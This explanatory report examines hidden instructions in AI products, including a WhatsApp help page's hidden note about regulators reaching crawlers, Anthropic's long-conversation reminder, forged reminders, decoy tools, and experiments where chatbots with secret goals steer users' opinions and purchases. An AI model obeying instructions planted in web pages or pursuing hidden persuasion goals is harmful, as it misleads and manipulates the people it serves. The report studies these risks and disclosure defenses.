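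The notes may also have reached other companies' AI systems. Cornelißen reports that, according to Redact's tests, WhatsApp's server sent the hidden text to the programs that collect web pages for Google and Bing. If another company's assistant read the full source of the deletion page, it would also have received WhatsApp's instruction about regulators. A well-trained assistant should disregard such an instruction because it comes from a website, not from the user or the deployer. Breckman didn't say whether other chatbots had read the notes or how long the notes had been exposed. Redact checked 300 help pages for Facebook and Instagram, which Meta also owns, and found no similar text.

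### Claude's long-conversation reminder

Anthropic adds some instructions directly to users' messages. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, included in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, lists six reminders and warnings that Claude might receive. Anthropic sends them when a classifier flags a message or some other condition is met. Judging by their names, several concern images, cybersecurity, ethics and intellectual property.

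Another is the long_conversation_reminder, which Anthropic confirms it adds to the end of the user's message. Anthropic says it does this to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations. After hours of conversation, the system prompt may be tens of thousands of tokens away from the latest message, and repeating the important rules near the end probably makes the model more likely to follow them.

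The prompt doesn't include the reminder's text, but users have posted what they say is a copy. It's about 500 words long and contains instructions to:

- avoid starting an answer with praise for the user's question or idea
- evaluate theories critically and point out errors or missing evidence
- watch for signs of mania, psychosis or loss of contact with reality, and raise any concerns openly
- step out of a role-play if the user seems confused about what Claude is

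This text comes from users, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. It is probably close to the real reminder, because the published prompt contains a very similar passage about mental health and an identical rule about emojis. However, Claude could have mixed parts of its system prompt into what users took for the reminder, so the match doesn't prove that the text is accurate.

The mental health passage in the published prompt ends with an exception for reasonable disagreements with Claude, which should not count as detachment from reality. The version in the reported reminder lacks this exception, so Claude could more easily mistake a user who defends an unusual theory for someone who is ill.

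### Complaints about the reminder

In *The Long Conversation Problem*, Fitzgerald objects both to the reminder's contents and to the fact that users could see it in Claude's displayed reasoning. Fitzgerald says that Claude then changed from a collaborator into a critic. One user reported that every long conversation eventually turned into a discussion of how annoying the reminders were. Others reportedly felt watched or began to doubt their own thinking.

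These are user reports, and Fitzgerald doesn't count them or compare conversations with and without the reminder. But a sudden change of tone is plausible, because if a user types 20 words and Anthropic adds 500, the user has written less than 4% of the message.

Because mental health crises are rare, a reminder triggered by length alone would go mostly to people who don't need the part about mental health. This matters if, as Fitzgerald complains, the reminder affects them. A classifier could send the reminder to fewer people, but it might miss some who need it.

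In 2026, Codependent AI's *the truth about long conversation reminders* said that many people had started getting the reminders again after Anthropic updated its policies on warnings and appeals. The post comes from users who treat chatbots as companions, some of whom had moved to Claude after OpenAI removed GPT-4o. It says that either the length of a conversation or a classifier can trigger the reminder. This is weak evidence, because at least part of the post is in the voice of the AI companion, and a model can be wrong about why it received a piece of text.

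Fitzgerald wants Anthropic to build such safeguards into training or otherwise keep them out of sight, but also wants users to get clear information about changes in Claude's behavior and to be able to refuse those changes. These demands are hard to combine. If the reminder had been hidden, users would still have noticed Claude becoming colder, but they would have known less about why and might have blamed the model or their own ideas.

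A user who is becoming delusional is better off if the reminder stops Claude from praising the delusion, and Anthropic avoids contributing to a tragedy. For a novelist in the middle of a long role-play, though, the reminder may be only an interruption. Anthropic could reduce this harm by making the reminder gentler and showing users a short notice when it applies.

### Telling the deployer's text from the user's

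Adding instructions to a user's message makes it harder for the model to tell who wrote them, because users can end their own messages with text labeled as coming from Anthropic. According to the published prompt, Anthropic will never send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions or conflicts with its values, so Claude should be suspicious of any supposed reminder that does. If Claude follows this rule, a forged reminder can make it stricter but not more permissive.

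Companies that build on Claude have a clearer way to add instructions partway through a conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* announces that developers using Claude Opus 4.8 can send system messages after a user's turn. Each message is labeled "system", so it doesn't have to appear as part of what the user wrote. Anthropic's servers can reuse their earlier work on a conversation as long as the beginning stays the same, so adding a message at the end also takes less computing than editing the system prompt at the start.

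The prompts that Anthropic publishes for its own apps leave out more than the tool descriptions. According to the current version of Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the core prompt has several versions, and the company publishes only one of them for current models. That version applies to some chats with web search off.

Willison found a likely example of unpublished text in September 2026. The new prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool that lets Claude end an abusive conversation, but Claude could still describe detailed rules for using it. When asked where the rules came from, Claude said that separate blocks of instructions followed the core prompt, one for each feature that was switched on, such as memory or web search. This account may be wrong, but it would explain why Claude could describe the rules.

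### Decoy tools in Claude Code

Some hidden text isn't meant to improve the answer. alex000kim, who found the pattern that looks for swearing in Claude Code's leaked source code, also found an option there to add decoy definitions of imaginary tools to the system prompt.

The decoys are aimed at firms that train their own models on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation. If a firm trained on sessions containing decoys, its model might learn to call tools that don't exist, which would make it less useful. The leaked code shows that Anthropic could add decoys, but not how often it did or whether they hindered anyone.

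The decoys serve Anthropic, not the programmer using Claude Code. They take up space in the context window and could distract the model. Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code lowered its coding performance, and nobody noticed before release, so decoys need the same testing as any other addition to the prompt.

Anthropic has a good reason not to identify the decoys, since a firm that knew which tools were fake could remove them from its data. Anthropic could still tell customers that their requests may contain decoys. WhatsApp's note about regulators also depended on secrecy, because anyone who read it would have learned that they could contact a regulator. But Anthropic meant the decoys to mislead competitors, while WhatsApp's note kept useful information from the person asking for help.

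## Experiments on how hidden instructions change answers and users' views

Nobody outside WhatsApp can test whether its note about regulators changed the chatbot's answers. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing a hidden instruction themselves and comparing the same model's results with and without it. Some experiments examine only the model's answers, while others also examine what people think or choose after reading them.

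### The same fact in the system prompt or the user's message

Deployers sometimes describe the user in the system prompt, for example as a student or a nurse, so that the model can adapt its answers. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a description has a different effect in the system prompt than in the user's message. They used six commercial models and 50 groups, covering religion, politics, health, ethnicity, sexuality and union membership. For example, either the system prompt described the user as a Christian or the user's message contained "I am a Christian".

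Each model then described all 50 groups to each kind of user, and a sentiment classifier scored how negative each description was. If sᵢⱼ is the score when the model describes group j to a user from group i, the bias for group j is

Bⱼ = maxᵢ sᵢⱼ − minᵢ sᵢⱼ

Neumann and colleagues averaged this over all the groups described. The table shows how much higher the average was when the description of the user was in the system prompt.

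| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |

When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists help to preserve economic inequality. For a nationalist, it wrote that centrists "lack the courage and conviction" to defend the nation. When users stated their politics in their own messages instead, both got nearly the same neutral description of centrists.

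Some of the difference probably comes from an extra instruction and not, as the title suggests, from the position of the text. The system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. The experiment is still good evidence that a line meant to personalize answers can change how a model describes other people without the user knowing the line exists.

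In a second test, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants and disaster relief. Neumann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ. For four cases without ties, τ is the difference between the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings and the number in opposite orders, divided by the total of six pairs. If two rankings are identical, swapping two neighboring cases in one of them reverses one pair, so τ falls from 1 to (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

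In the transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the user's message described the user as Black. When the system prompt contained the description instead, the model ranked them A, C, B, D and wrote in an imitation of African American speech. In five of the six models, descriptions in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the model's usual order than descriptions in the user's message did. But the larger models showed the opposite pattern when the prompt only hinted at the user's identity through habits and values. The evidence that a description's position affects decisions is therefore weaker than the evidence that the description itself does.

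### A writing assistant with an opinion

In an early experiment on people, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others got suggestions from GPT-3, which had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is either good or bad. The model tended to follow the writer's existing argument, so the software repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Anthropic's long-conversation reminder uses a similar approach.

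People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, so laziness alone doesn't explain the effect. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Opinions shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, which is small but would matter if millions of people used the same assistant.

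The control group had no assistant, so comparing it with one of the other groups doesn't separate the effect of the assistant's opinion from the effect of having suggestions at all. But the two assistants moved people in opposite directions, which is hard to explain except by the assistants' different opinions.

Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. If this holds more widely, user complaints will expose a political instruction mainly when users disagree with the views it promotes.

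### Chatbots with a party line

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, roughly half Democrats and half Republicans, talk to GPT-3.5. They gave the model hidden instructions to take a liberal position with some participants and a conservative position with others, and no such instructions with a control group. In one task, participants discussed obscure political topics. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans.

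Participants shifted their budgets toward the chatbot's politics, even when they belonged to the other party. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 points more.

The results on political topics were less uniform. The conservative chatbot reduced support for liberal positions among members of both parties, but the liberal chatbot didn't increase it, apparently because the neutral model had already moved people in that direction. Comparison with a control group therefore measures only the effect of the hidden instruction, not any slant the model already had.

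In the biased groups, 54% of participants correctly said that the chatbot was biased, a much larger share than noticed the slant in the writing assistant. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing the bias protected people from it, although the study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The biased chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasized different considerations, such as safety or equality, which can slant an answer without making any statement in it false.

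### Advice with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 participants invented situations with one good option and three harmful ones. The chatbot could therefore lead people away from a right answer, unlike in the experiments on politics, where there was none. Some participants chose a product or shop, such as a fitness tracker within a budget. Others decided how to deal with an emotional problem, such as criticism at work. Participants rated the options, talked to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

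The control group's version had instructions to serve the user. A second version had a secret goal of promoting one harmful option. Its prompt listed a reward of 100 points for getting the user to choose that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third version had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the second version, compared with 12.8% in the control group. The hidden goal also had a large effect on purchases, adding 26.5 percentage points according to the paper's abstract (62.3% against 35.8%) but 33.1 according to its results section (61.4% against 28.3%). The list of tactics made no significant difference to how often people switched, which suggests that a deployer wouldn't need expertise in manipulation.

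Sabour and colleagues didn't ask participants whether the chatbot had a hidden motive, but in the purchasing situations, 13.2% of those with the second version and 28.9% of those with the third mentioned signs of one. In the emotional situations, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%. Others may have had suspicions they didn't mention. All the products were imaginary, so participants may have been less careful than they would be with their own money.

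### Hidden advertising

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) made the choice more realistic by promising participants the book they picked. They recruited 2,012 Americans who read e-books and had them choose from a catalog of about 5,500 titles, using either a search page or a chatbot. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

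| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| At the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

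The last column shows what share of the books participants named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, which is the main reason the scores are low. Even when the persuasive chatbot had no instructions to hide its aim, only 22.3% of participants thought it was biased.

Hiding its aim made the chatbot less persuasive, because it toned down the methods that revealed that aim. The strongest predictors of a shopper choosing a sponsored book were warnings about the other books and dull, brief descriptions of them. A shopper who watches only for exaggerated praise could easily miss these tactics.

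The steering did little visible harm here. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept theirs about as often as the others. This is unsurprising, since the sponsored books were chosen at random from the catalog and should have been as good as the rest. A chatbot that promotes worse or more expensive products could do much more harm.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently nudged them to. It then tests 12 models and four requests that users can add to protect themselves. The best request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of about 47 in ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. However, users have to know to add the request.

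OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and the ads reportedly reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks. This shows that there is a commercial incentive, but not that advertisers influence the answers.

### Slanted prompts that users can read

A company can also steer a model by suggesting prompts for users to send, without adding anything to the system prompt. In *LLM Whisperer*, Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2024) found that subtly rewording a prompt could raise the chance that a model mentioned a chosen brand or political subject by as much as 78 percentage points, though the average increase across the many combinations of prompts and targets was much lower.

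The researchers then asked 845 people to imagine shopping with a chatbot. Each person saw either an ordinary or a reworded prompt and an answer to it, and rated both on qualities such as clarity and satisfaction. In 42 of 48 comparisons, the ratings for the two versions were statistically equivalent. In four of the six product categories, people were more likely to pick the promoted brand after the reworded prompt. For parcel delivery, the share who picked it rose from 10.6% to 41.4%.

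Lin and colleagues chose prompts that had shown especially large effects, so these increases are not typical. The reworded prompts looked normal, but nobody saw both versions side by side, so people might have been able to tell them apart. Still, even with the complete prompt in front of them, users couldn't see what its wording would do. The instructions behind Grok's posts in July 2025 had the same problem, since most of them looked harmless.

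### Telling users about the steering

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared this kind of notice with a fuller one. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot's hidden instructions were to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and a card quoting those instructions.

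Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice and by 13.1 with the label. The label failed because at least 98% of people realized they were talking to an AI even without it. When people could see the instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favored stronger penalties for it, which gives a campaign good reason not to disclose its instructions voluntarily.

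Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, got an even larger reduction by pointing out manipulation during the conversation. They tested 488 people who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about money toward risky decisions. About half of them saw a notice warning of manipulation after the chatbot's third reply. From then on, their screen marked manipulative replies, and they could click to see the tactic and the hidden goal behind it. This group's beliefs moved 78% less toward the chatbot's goal than the control group's did.

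This method isn't yet usable against an uncooperative deployer, because the warnings' accuracy depended on the software being able to read the chatbot's plan for each reply. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the conversation alone, its agreement with human reviewers was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two reviewers didn't agree very well with each other either, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49.

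Some of the benefit in both experiments may also be artificial, because people who have just read that a chatbot is manipulative may be reluctant to admit that they changed their minds.

Less specific warnings have done worse. The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, but the published margins of error suggest the true reduction could be anything from zero to about 12 points. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three warnings on 2,610 people using an AI that was too ready to agree with them. The two that mentioned this tendency slightly lowered people's trust in the AI but didn't reduce its influence.

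One possible explanation is that a warning helps most when it tells people what the chatbot is meant to persuade them to do or think. A label can identify one book as an advertisement, but it doesn't reveal that the chatbot's lukewarm description of the next book is part of the same sales pitch. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also can't tell which part of their card made the difference, because it disclosed the position, the method and the secrecy together.

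If the explanation is right, publishing a long system prompt on a separate website would protect few users. The card, which worked, showed people a few relevant instructions immediately before the conversation. WhatsApp could have done something similar by telling locked-out users that its chatbot had instructions not to recommend regulators.

Warnings can also make people distrust good information. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) finds that short messages suggesting ChatGPT favors the opposing party made it 28% less effective at correcting mistaken beliefs, even though it was told to be truthful. A warning should therefore describe an instruction the model has, and someone other than the deployer needs to be able to check that it does.

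### Lasting effects and real deployers

These experiments on people measured opinions or choices within a single session, usually minutes after the conversation. They can't show whether the changes last or whether they grow when somebody uses the same slanted assistant every day. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite other experiments in which a chatbot's effect on attitudes sometimes lasted for weeks. Daily use could also weaken the effect if people gradually learn to recognize the slant.

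The experiments also cannot measure how often deployers secretly steer users. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves and often made them strong on purpose, or chose topics on which people were easy to persuade. Grok's instruction to ignore critical sources and WhatsApp's note about regulators show that real deployers sometimes write instructions against users' interests. But both became known because the text was exposed, and nobody knows how many similar instructions remain hidden.
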